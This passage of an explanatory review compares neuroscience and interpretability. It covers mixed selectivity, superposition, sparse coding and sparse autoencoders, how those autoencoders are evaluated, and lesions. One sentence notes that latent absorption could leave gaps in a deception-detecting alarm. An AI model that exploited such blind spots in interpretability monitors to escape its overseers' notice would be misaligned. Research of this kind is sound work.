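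These results are compatible with Vinken's, which concerned how much a cell prefers faces to objects, not which faces it prefers. Shi, Bi and colleagues think the early code detects that a face is present and the late one helps tell faces apart. Johannes Fahrenfort, an outside researcher interviewed for The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), is less sure and suggests the switch could reflect a change in conscious experience. Another, Grace Lindsay, thinks neuroscientists should give up the idea that a cell has fixed tuning.

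Averaging a cell's spikes over one long window can mix two codes. Wang and Ponce, for example, scored pictures in their image searches by the firing between 50 and 200 milliseconds. For a face cell, the winning picture in such a search may be a compromise between what drives the cell early and what drives it late. This problem does not arise in a convolutional network without feedback, because each unit has a single activation for each image.

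### Mixed selectivity

Outside the visual cortex, many cells are even harder to label. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 cells from the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and following rules. The cells came from two monkeys that were shown a sequence of two pictures and had to remember both the pictures and their order. In one task the monkeys judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the other they picked out the two pictures by looking at them in the right order. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions.

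Many cells responded to combinations of the task and the pictures. To measure the information in these combinations, Rigotti and colleagues altered the data so that no cell's average response differed between, say, the two tasks. They could still decode the task from the population. A cell might fire more for one sequence in the first task and more for another in the second, and these differences cancel in the average. The researchers kept the selective cells and removed only their average preference, although some later accounts say that they excluded these cells.

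Such combinations can be useful to whatever receives the cells' signals. Suppose a monkey must look left when shown a cat and right when shown a dog, but the rule reverses when a light is on. Let *A* be 1 if the light is on and *B* be 1 if the animal is a dog, with each 0 otherwise. The monkey should look right if exactly one of them is 1, a function known as exclusive-or. One cell signals *A*, another signals *B*, and a downstream cell fires if *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*B* exceeds a threshold *θ*, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights.

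No choice of weights works. The downstream cell must fire when only *A* is 1 and when only *B* is 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *θ*, and their sum must exceed 2*θ*. It must not fire when both are 0 or when both are 1, so 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ must each be at most *θ*. Since *θ* is then at least 0, *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ* ≤ 2*θ*, which is a contradiction.

A third cell that fires only when *A* and *B* are both 1 solves the problem:

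| *A* | *B* | Mixed cell, *AB* | *A* + *B* − 2*AB* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mixing must be nonlinear. A cell that responds with *A* + *B* adds nothing, because the downstream cell could already compute that sum. The two pure cells place the four conditions at the corners of a square, and the mixed cell lifts one corner out of the plane. A linear readout can make 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no divisions of a square's corners, and all 16 once the corners no longer lie in a plane.

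Rigotti and colleagues measured how many dimensions the prefrontal activity filled in this sense. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory and evidence, reports that the estimate reached its maximum once the researchers had enlarged the population by resampling. Simulated cells with pure selectivity and the same noise did not reach that maximum. When the monkeys made mistakes, the number of dimensions dropped, although the researchers could still decode the pictures. This suggests that the monkeys needed the combinations to choose correctly, but a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the drop.

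Other recordings show less mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) reports only limited nonlinear mixing in either area. Mixing can also limit generalisation, because a readout that relies on specific combinations may fail on a new one. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), monkeys compared two numbers, and their prefrontal cortex contained both pure and mixed cells. By the time of the decision, "same" or "different" occupied only a few dimensions that did not depend on the numbers, and the decision generalised to new pairs.

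Nonlinear combinations of image properties are common in the visual cortex from V1 onwards. The two-pixel cell in the spike-triggered covariance example fired only when its pixels differed, which is an exclusive-or, and complex cells perform a similar operation on light and dark stripes. Late in the pathway, the mixing looks more orderly than in the prefrontal cortex. An IT cell's response depends on an object's position as well as its identity, but DiCarlo and colleagues note that the objects that excite a cell most in one position tend to do so in others, with the rest following in the same order. This makes it easier for a linear readout to identify an object wherever it appears.

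### Superposition

Artificial units can also respond to several things because the network represents more features than it has units. Each feature then gets a direction in activity space, which has one axis for each unit's activation. Only as many directions as there are units can all be at right angles, so some must overlap, which is called superposition. The definition that Shi, Li and colleagues use requires both overlapping directions and a single decoder that can recover each feature's value to within a chosen error.

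Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with three colours in two units, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0)

green = (−1/2, √3/2)

blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The first unit's activation goes up for red and down for green and blue, so nobody could give it a single colour as a label. To read a colour back, we multiply the units' activity by that colour's direction and add the results. The interference between two colours is what this readout picks up from the wrong one. For red and green it is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2, and the other pairs give the same number. Turning negative readouts into zero, as many artificial units do, removes the interference when only one colour is present:

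| Colours present | Activity of the two units | Readouts for red, green, blue | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two colours, the readout identifies the right ones but halves their strength. With all three, the activity is the same as with no colour, so no decoder could tell them apart. Other combinations also produce identical activity, such as a dark red made of 1/3 part red alone and a salmon pink made of 1 part red, 2/3 green and 2/3 blue.

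Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. Shi, Li and colleagues show this with an even smaller example, in which a single number, *f*₁ − *f*₂, stores two features. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, independently of the other. A decoder reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative one as the second, and it is wrong only when both features are present. The share of each feature's variance that it recovers is

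1 − *p*/(1 − *p*)

This is 89% if each feature is present a tenth of the time, and 99% if it is present a hundredth of the time. A purely linear decoder never recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are. So a poor score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent.

A unit can respond to several things without superposition. If two features start on separate units and their directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the directions become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both units now respond to both features. But the interference is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so a linear decoder still recovers both features perfectly. The units are polysemantic only because the feature directions do not line up with them.

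| Example | Does any unit respond to several features? | Is the combination nonlinear? | Do feature directions overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, one per unit | No | No | No |
| The same features rotated by 45 degrees | Yes | No | No |
| Three colours in two units | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cells for *A*, *B* and *AB* | Yes | Yes | No |

Polysemanticity, superposition and mixed selectivity are easy to confuse because all three are associated with neurons or units that are hard to label. Polysemanticity describes only what a unit responds to. Superposition represents many features in fewer dimensions, whereas nonlinear mixed selectivity represents a few variables in more dimensions. Superposition also depends on most features being absent most of the time, while in a typical mixed-selectivity experiment every variable has a value on every trial.

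### Why units respond to several things

The best evidence that mixing helps computation comes from the prefrontal cortex, and it applies to tasks that require combining variables. Mixing can hurt when the task is to recover each variable separately. Shi, Li and colleagues describe a model by Orhan and Ma in which each neuron responds to a weighted average of two stimuli. In that model, mixing impaired recovery of the stimuli more than halving the neurons' sensitivity or doubling the ratio of noise to signal in their firing did.

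Whether a cell counts as mixed also depends on the experimenter's list of variables. The *AB* cell in the exclusive-or example mixes *A* and *B*, but it would count as perfectly selective if the list included "dog while the light is on". Similarly, a prefrontal cell that looks disordered might be selective for a variable the experimenter didn't list.

The evidence for compression comes mainly from small networks trained on artificial data with known features. These networks learn superposition when features are rare and units are scarce. Because features in superposition interfere, an attacker can change the network's output by pushing many of them slightly at once. In one such network, this vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. In another experiment, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed on networks with as many dimensions as features. In large trained networks, nobody knows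 the true features, and Shi, Li and colleagues write that researchers have not measured how much polysemanticity comes from superposition. Polysemantic units also appear in networks with more capacity than they need.

It is unclear whether the brain needs this kind of compression. V1 has at least 30 cells for every LGN cell that feeds it, but it could still have fewer cells than there are features worth representing.

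Units may also be hard to label because they are the wrong things to study. This is most plausible in a transformer's residual stream, where nothing favours one set of axes over another. In a feed-forward layer, each unit applies its own nonlinearity, which is some reason to expect features to line up with units. But units that look interpretable are weak evidence of this, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top examples for random directions in a language model shared a theme about as often as those for its units.

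Brains may be under stronger pressure than artificial networks to line features up with single neurons. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that biological constraints can shape single cells so that their tuning reveals the algorithm. Its examples include dopamine neurons, whose firing helped researchers recognise that the brain uses a particular kind of reinforcement learning. Lad and colleagues succeeded in describing V1 and V4 cells in words, which they take as further evidence that single neurons are often interpretable, at least if researchers search enough images. This evidence covers only the cells that their digital twins predicted well.

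These explanations can all be true of different neurons, or even of the same one. For language models, compression is a reasonable working assumption, but a polysemantic unit is not by itself evidence for it over the others. The difference matters in practice because a rotation is enough to fix the problem if the axes are wrong, whereas superposition requires methods that look for more features than there are units.

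### Category-selective units in networks and brains

Some artificial units resemble face cells. Brain scans of people show regions that respond most to faces, places, bodies or written words, and Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, used the same kind of test to find units with these preferences in image networks. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found that such preferences emerge even in networks that learn without category labels, so a network can develop face-selective units without a special mechanism for faces.

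A network unit and a brain region can both prefer faces but differ in their other responses. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) compared 35 networks with nine category-selective regions in eight people, using 515 photographs. All the trained networks but none of the untrained ones had category-selective units. For how strongly each region responded to each photograph, the median correlation was 0.71 between people and 0.56 between networks and people. For the detailed pattern of activity within a region, the figures were 0.47 and 0.21.

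The selective units differed systematically from the corresponding brain regions. The human face region responds about as much to animal faces as to human ones, the place region responds less when a scene contains people, and the body region is only weakly sensitive to clothing. The selective units showed none of these patterns. They were also neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain regions' responses, so much of the useful information was in other units. Brain scans pool the activity of many neurons, so we can't tell from this comparison whether single cells and single units differ in the same ways.

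Another difference is that category-selective cells cluster together in the cortex, while the units of a standard network have no spatial location. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a network whose units do have locations. Its selective units form clusters, which the researchers used to search for new selective areas in brain recordings of people watching videos. They found three areas. One was already known, and another responds to animals such as snakes, birds and primates.

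### From single cells to populations

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces how neuroscientists moved beyond studying single cells. One early success was in the motor cortex, which controls movement. A cell there fires most when a monkey moves its arm in one direction, but it also fires for nearby directions, so its firing rate alone doesn't identify the direction. In 1986 Georgopoulos and colleagues represented each cell as an arrow pointing in its preferred direction, with a length that depended on its firing rate. The sum of the arrows pointed close to the direction in which the arm moved.

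Other researchers turned to the geometry of population activity. For every pair of images, they measure how different the population's responses are, and then compare the resulting table with one from another animal or an artificial network. This avoids having to match up individual cells, but superposition can distort the result. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that if two systems compress the same *n* features into *m* units each, at random and independently, their expected similarity is about

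*m* / (*m* + *n*)

With 1,000 features in 100 units, the score is only 0.09, even though the two systems represent exactly the same features. Systems that share fewer features can score higher if they compress their features less. Linear regression, which researchers often use to compare networks with IT, has the same weakness. In principle, this could partly explain why the match with IT falls among the most accurate image networks, but Linsley and colleagues' experiment suggests that those networks also use different parts of the image.

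Activity also changes over time, and for some tasks its path is more informative than any cell's tuning. In 2013 Mante and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. Information about both reached the prefrontal cortex whichever one the monkey had to report. Mante's team trained an artificial network on the same task, and its activity suggested how the irrelevant information could have no effect on the decision. Both kinds of input changed the network's activity, but only the relevant kind moved it lastingly towards a decision. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* examines single units in a network trained on a similar task. About 22% of them responded to both a rule and a sensory stimulus, so that explanation would have been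 hard to find by studying one unit at a time.

Interpretability researchers have followed much the same route, from units to directions and then to larger structures. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional plane of activity. A single direction can't represent this circle. When they changed the position in the plane, the model's answers to questions about days changed too, which shows that the model uses the plane. But Shi, Li and colleagues point out that a circle can also arise when a network compresses several correlated features that each have their own direction, so researchers still dispute whether the circle is one feature or many.

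## Sparse coding, from the visual cortex to sparse autoencoders

Separating features in superposition requires a method that looks for more directions than there are units. Many sets of directions fit the activity equally well, so researchers usually choose among them by assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once. Interpretability researchers took this approach from a theory of V1 that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996 and 1997, several years before the two estimated how much of V1 was unexplained.

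### Olshausen and Field's model

Olshausen and Field turned Barlow's idea that a few active cells should represent a stimulus fully into an optimisation problem, which Olshausen, in *What I think the other 85% is doing*, a talk from 2004, sets out in full. The model treats a small patch of an image, **s**, as a weighted sum of patterns:

**s** = *a*₁**φ**₁ + *a*₂**φ**₂ + … + *a*ₙ**φ**ₙ + noise

The patterns **φ**₁ to **φ**ₙ form a dictionary, which is the same for every image. The coefficients *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are different for each image, and in the theory each one is the activity of a V1 neuron. If the dictionary has more patterns than the patch has pixels, many sets of coefficients reproduce the same patch. The model chooses the set with the lowest cost:

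cost = |**s** − *a*₁**φ**₁ − … − *a*ₙ**φ**ₙ|² + *λ*(|*a*₁| + … + |*a*ₙ|)

The first part is the squared error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by *λ*. The sum of absolute values is a common choice of penalty because it pushes small coefficients all the way to zero.

Take a patch of two pixels and a dictionary of three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If each pattern were an ordinary filter, the image (1, 1) would activate all three, with outputs of 1, 1 and 1.41. With *λ* = 0.2, the cheapest solution uses only the third:

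| Patterns used | Coefficients | Squared error | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Third | 1.31 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The coefficient is 1.31 rather than 1.41 because the penalty favours less activity, even though this leaves a small error. The first two patterns match the image quite well but get coefficients of zero because the third already accounts for it. In Olshausen's network version of the model, neurons compete like this by inhibiting one another in proportion to how much their patterns overlap. A neuron's response therefore depends on its neighbours' activity as well as on its own filter.

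To learn the dictionary, the algorithm starts with random patterns and alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the dictionary fixed and find the cheapest coefficients for each of many image patches.
2. Keep the coefficients fixed and change each pattern slightly to reduce the error. The change to **φ**ᵢ is proportional to the average of *a*ᵢ**r**, where **r** is the part of the image that the current sum fails to reproduce.

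The algorithm must also keep the patterns at a fixed length. Otherwise it could reduce the penalty simply by making the patterns longer and the coefficients smaller.

When Olshausen and Field trained the model on natural scenes, the patterns became small patches of stripes at particular angles and spacings, much like the receptive fields of simple cells, even though the training objective had no terms for edges, angles or V1. Olshausen's talk shows a dictionary of 200 patterns for image patches of 12 by 12 pixels.

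### What the model explained about V1

The Gabor formula describes a simple cell's filter but doesn't explain why the cell has that filter. Sparse coding offers a reason. Natural scenes contain many edges and contours, so a dictionary of short oriented stripes can reproduce most patches with only a few active patterns.

The match between sparse coding's filters and those in V1 is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because AlexNet learned similar filters though it was trained only to label photographs. Several objectives evidently produce Gabor-like filters on natural images, so we can't tell from their presence in V1 which objective, if any, shaped the cortex.

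The theory also leaves out most of what V1 cells do. Olshausen himself listed its main problems. A small change in the image can activate a completely different set of neurons. The model assumes that the coefficients are independent, but they depend strongly on one another. And because the model is linear, it was unclear how to extend it to a hierarchy of stages. To deal with the dependencies, he suggested giving each neuron a pair of patterns, with one number for their overall strength and another for the position of the stripes, which makes the model similar to the energy model.

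Not all visual neurons are sparse. Karantzas and colleagues measured how unevenly neurons in three visual areas of the mouse respond to natural images, and found a continuous range from cells that respond strongly to a few images to cells that respond to many.

The learned patterns still help predict responses. Wu and colleagues modeled macaque V1 cells better with a sparse-coding dictionary than with Gabor filters. But this doesn't show that V1 computes the coefficients the way the theory proposes.

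### From images to a network's own activity

The same mathematics can decompose any list of numbers, including the activity of a network layer. The AI safety company Conjecture tested this on artificial activity with known features in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Its researchers were surprised that a very simple network could recover those features. This network, a sparse autoencoder, takes the activity of a layer, **h**, and computes

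**z** = *f*(**Eh** + **b**)

**ĥ** = **Dz** + **c**

The encoder, **E**, turns the activity into a longer list of numbers, **z**, most of which the nonlinearity *f* sets to zero. The decoder, **D**, turns that list back into an approximation of the original activity, **ĥ**. Training adjusts both, along with the constants **b** and **c**, to reduce

loss = |**h** − **ĥ**|² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

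This is Olshausen and Field's objective function in different notation. The columns of **D** are the dictionary, and the numbers in **z** are the coefficients, which can no longer be negative. Researchers call the entries of **z** latents, which distinguishes them from the features they are supposed to represent. The main difference in method is that sparse coding searches for the best coefficients for every input, while the encoder approximates them in one step, which saves a great deal of computation on large models.

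A more important change is in what the method explains. Olshausen and Field treated images as the data and neurons as the sparse factors behind them. Templeton and colleagues point out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a sparse autoencoder treats the neurons (here, artificial units) as the data and looks for sparse factors behind those. In Olshausen and Field's theory, V1 does the job of the autoencoder, because it spreads signals from the LGN over many more cells.

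The change of target also removes an important check. Olshausen and Field could compare their dictionary with earlier measurements of simple cells by other laboratories, but nobody has an independent list of a language model's features to compare with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

The early results were still encouraging. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer, and Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied them to other small models. Some latents responded to DNA sequences or legal language, and the latents scored higher on automated tests of interpretability than directions found by other methods. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Some latents responded to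 flaws in computer code, flattery or deception, and setting one of these to a high value changed the model's output in the expected way. Shi and colleagues add that these were selected successes, with the strength of the interventions tuned by hand, and that Templeton's team thought it had found only a tiny fraction of the model's features.

### When should the method find the right features?

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tried to give this work a firmer basis with a three-step argument. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026).

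The argument starts with **identifiability**, the question of whether a network's activity determines the variables that produced its input. In a simple demonstration, Klindt and colleagues added an image network's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the network's activity for a picture of both. This held across ten examples, but the same test failed on raw pixels.

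A theorem by Reizinger and colleagues gives conditions under which the relation between the underlying variables and the activity must be linear. It assumes that a particular kind of random process generates the images from those variables, that the network reaches the best possible value of its training objective, and that the network has as many units as there are variables. The last assumption fails under superposition, where the network has fewer units than variables, and Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

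Even if features added perfectly, their sum would not show which color belongs to which shape. A blue triangle and a red square give the same sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" as a red triangle and a blue square.

**Compressed sensing** is the theory of recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a shorter list of weighted sums. If there are *N* possible features and at most *K* are active at once, recovery is likely to succeed when the number of units, *M*, is greater than roughly

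*K* ln(*N*/*K*)

times a constant. With a million features and 100 active at once, this comes to about 920, so a layer of a few thousand units may be large enough. But the guarantee assumes that we know each feature's direction, whereas an autoencoder has to learn them. It also applies to a full search for the coefficients, which can be too slow to be practical, and not to a one-step encoder.

The two-pixel example shows why one step may not be enough. Suppose we want (*c*, 0) to activate only the first latent, (0, *c*) only the second and (*c*, *c*) only the third, at every brightness *c*. The third latent computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* and sets negative results to zero. Its response to (*c*, *c*) must grow in proportion to *c*, so *b* has to be zero. It must not respond to (*c*, 0) or (0, *c*), so neither *w*₁ nor *w*₂ can be positive. The latent then can't respond to (*c*, *c*) either.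 Klindt and colleagues cite a general proof that the standard encoder falls short of the best possible recovery, and evidence that encoders with an extra layer do better.

Researchers also need a way to tell whether recovery has worked. Klindt and colleagues propose using interpretability as a stand-in for correctness, on the assumption that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of features. One test shows people several words that strongly activate a unit, plus an intruder, and asks them to find the intruder. The intruder is easy to find in "one, two, three, elephant". In a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues, a sparse method raised accuracy on such a test from 46% to 92%. However, some sets are ambiguous, such as "apple, orange, android", where the intruder could be "android" or, if the theme is operating systems, "orange".

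The assumption helps only if wrong directions usually look worse than right ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already cast doubt on this by finding convincing themes for random directions, and later tests showed the same problem in sparse autoencoders.

### Scores that random networks and random directions can match

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models and on copies with randomized weights. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a text had activated the latent. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores stayed near chance when the input for each word was new random noise every time the word appeared,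 so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

A random network can score well because language is already sparse. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves much of this structure. An autoencoder can then find a latent for a particular word, and "responds to this word" describes it accurately. But when Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each latent, they found that latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models mostly still responded to only one or a few. The random versions of the smallest models also scored noticeably worse.

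Tests with a known answer separate trained and random networks much better. Shi and colleagues describe a study of transformers trained on chess transcripts, where researchers know the position of every piece. On a measure of how well single latents identify properties of the board, autoencoders scored 0.48 on the trained network and 0.11 on a random one. Autoencoders therefore find things the network has learned. But simple supervised probes scored 0.98, so autoencoders miss a lot of information that is easy to read out.

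Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised the autoencoder instead. In one version, each dictionary direction had to stay close to its random starting point throughout training. It did almost as well as a normal autoencoder on four standard tests:

| Test | Normal autoencoder | Directions kept near random start |
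|---|---|---|
| Share of activity variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a latent's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These autoencoders could still learn a good deal, because "close" allowed their directions to turn by up to 37 degrees from where they started. In this model's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, where 1 means they are identical. A 37-degree turn can raise a direction's similarity from 0 to 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting position.

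When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance reproduced fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. The score for identifying concepts barely fell, probably because some of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance. Makelov and colleagues found that fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones on another task, which required reproducing a specific change in the model's behaviour with a few edits. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgement of the method.

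They also generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. When all the features were equally common, one popular type of autoencoder reproduced about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The problem is hard because the compressed-sensing formula, even without its constant, gives 20 × ln(3,200/20) ≈ 101 dimensions, more than the 100 available. Even so, an autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents (TopK) found 99.9% of the directions. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, while the others found between 7% and 9%, mostly the common ones. Reproducing the activity well is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features,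 especially rare ones.

### Latents that depend on the training run

Different autoencoders can also divide up the same activity in different ways. Shi and colleagues describe how Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents are "canonical", meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken down further. They took latents that a small autoencoder lacked from a larger one and added them to the small one. Its error fell by about 10%, so it had been incomplete. They then trained a new autoencoder on the 49,152 dictionary directions of an existing one. With only 2,304 latents, about four of them active for each direction, the new autoencoder reproduced 55% of the variance in those directions. Many latents therefore seem to be combinations of simpler units, although this analysis doesn't show whether the language model uses the combinations or the simpler units.

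The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. In the two-pixel example, suppose (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for the other properties of the word "short". Using both latents for "short" requires a total activity of about 2, while a single latent for the combination requires only 1.41. An autoencoder can therefore learn a "starts with S" latent that isn't active for "short". Chanin and colleagues found this case in the language model Gemma-2-2B and called the problem absorption. Across many autoencoders, they estimated average absorption rates of up to about 35% on this spelling task. Someone who looked only at the words that activate the latent would see that they start with S but miss the exceptions. If someone used a latent for deception as an alarm, similar exceptions could be dangerous.

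Penalties can also split features that are not combinations. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters and found that a dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. So the more specific latents in a larger autoencoder do not necessarily correspond to finer distinctions in the model.

Chance also affects which latents an autoencoder learns. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

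Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Word fragments were mentioned in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, but in only 11% of those of stable latents. The stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

However, the unstable latents together covered much the same region of activity space in every run, so they are not just noise. As with the filters that Rust and colleagues found in V1, the data seem to determine the region but not the individual directions within it, so one run's choice of directions is no more correct than another's. For such latents, researchers should describe the whole region. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled stable latents from several runs to build a new autoencoder, which was more reproducible and nearly as accurate.

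### Practical tasks and newer designs

A decomposition can be useful even if it isn't unique, but sparse autoencoders have often lost to simpler methods on practical tasks. In a benchmark reported by Shi and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tried to make language models write about each of 500 chosen concepts. The score, from 0 to 2, combined fluency, following instructions and mentioning the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89. Shifting the model's activity by the average difference between texts with and without the concept scored 0.24, and using sparse autoencoders scored 0.17. Kantamneni and colleagues tested concept detection under conditions that might favour autoencoders, such as scarce or mislabelled data, but logistic regression did better on average in every condition.

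Part of the problem was how researchers chose the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose them using labelled examples instead of the benchmark's automatic labels and got much better results from autoencoders, though still not as good as prompting. This suggests that the latents are better than the benchmark indicated, but it weakens the case for using them, because the simpler methods need labelled examples too.

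Sparse autoencoders have a clearer advantage when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted them. They found the 67 latents in a small language model that most affected the classifier, and a person switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-classified group rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off 55 random latents changed nothing. The person needed descriptions of the latents good enough to distinguish gender from profession, but no balanced examples.

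Newer designs address specific faults. TopK removes the penalty that shrinks coefficients, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries, in which the first few latents must reproduce the activity as well as they can without the rest. This helps keep general features active when more specific ones are present. In a comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, a Matryoshka design ranked first on five of eight measures and showed less absorption as it grew. But when all the features in Korznikov's artificial data were equally common, the Matryoshka design found only 0.03% of them, while the simpler TopK design found nearly all. Transcoders are a bigger change, because they learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the activity at a single point.

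### Sparse methods on recorded neurons

Neuroscientists have begun to use these methods on brain data, though rarely in the way that interpretability researchers use them on language models. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes DUNL, a sparse autoencoder that decomposes a neuron's firing over time into a sum of a few typical responses, each with its own start time and strength. DUNL separated the responses of dopamine neurons into two components, one for how noticeable an event was and one for how valuable it was, and it can do this on single trials. Ba asks whether such components are the true ones, since a person has to label them afterwards.

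*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash et al., 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to a transformer trained to work out what mice were seeing from recordings of neurons in their visual cortex. The autoencoder expanded the transformer's 64 internal numbers into 192 latents. A typical latent responded to about 40% of the combinations of angle and flicker rate in moving stripes, compared with 90% for the original numbers, partly because the autoencoder let only about 20 latents be active at once. More surprisingly, some latents corresponded to genetically distinct types of inhibitory neuron, which the transformer had not been trained to identify. Accuracy at recognising the angle fell from about 45% to just over 40%. But the latents describe the transformer, which may organise the information differently from the mice's neurons.

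In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) also applied sparsity to the model, converting a language model's word representations into sparse concepts. They used these concepts to predict brain scans of people listening to stories. They matched the predictions of ordinary models and could also separate overlapping maps of time, space and number. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports that replacing an image network's units with sparse latents improves its match with the visual cortex. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that superposition can hide similarities between systems.

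None of these studies shows that visual neurons hold features in superposition. A direct test would require training an autoencoder on the joint activity of a large population of neurons, and such data are scarce. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500 million words or word fragments, with every unit recorded and no noise, while Karantzas and colleagues had a few hundred neurons per area and thousands of photographs. If a feature is spread across many cells that the experimenter did not record, no choice of penalty will recover it. And if Olshausen and Field were right about V1, its neurons already form a sparse code, so an autoencoder would have little left to separate.

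## Lesions and ablations

A lesion is damage to part of the brain, whether from a stroke, surgery or an injected toxin. Researchers study lesions because recording brain activity can't show whether the brain uses that activity. If an animal loses an ability when some tissue is damaged, its brain must have relied on that tissue in some way. Interpretability researchers ablate parts of artificial networks for the same reason, usually by replacing the activity of a unit or a direction with zero or some other uninformative value.

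When someone loses an ability after brain damage, researchers usually conclude that the damaged part was necessary for it. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the example of the patient H.M., who had severe trouble forming new memories after surgeons removed tissue that included much of his hippocampus. Neuroscientists inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories.

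A deficit in one task is weak evidence, because a damaged brain may do worse at everything. Experimenters look for another task that the same lesion spares, a result called a single dissociation. But the impaired task may still just be harder, since general damage would show up there first. In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs task A and spares task B, while a lesion somewhere else impairs B and spares A. Difficulty can't explain both results, because A can't be both harder and easier than B.

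All of these inferences assume that the rest of the brain works as it did before the lesion and that no other part of it could have done the destroyed tissue's job.

### Damage to V1 and to the motion area

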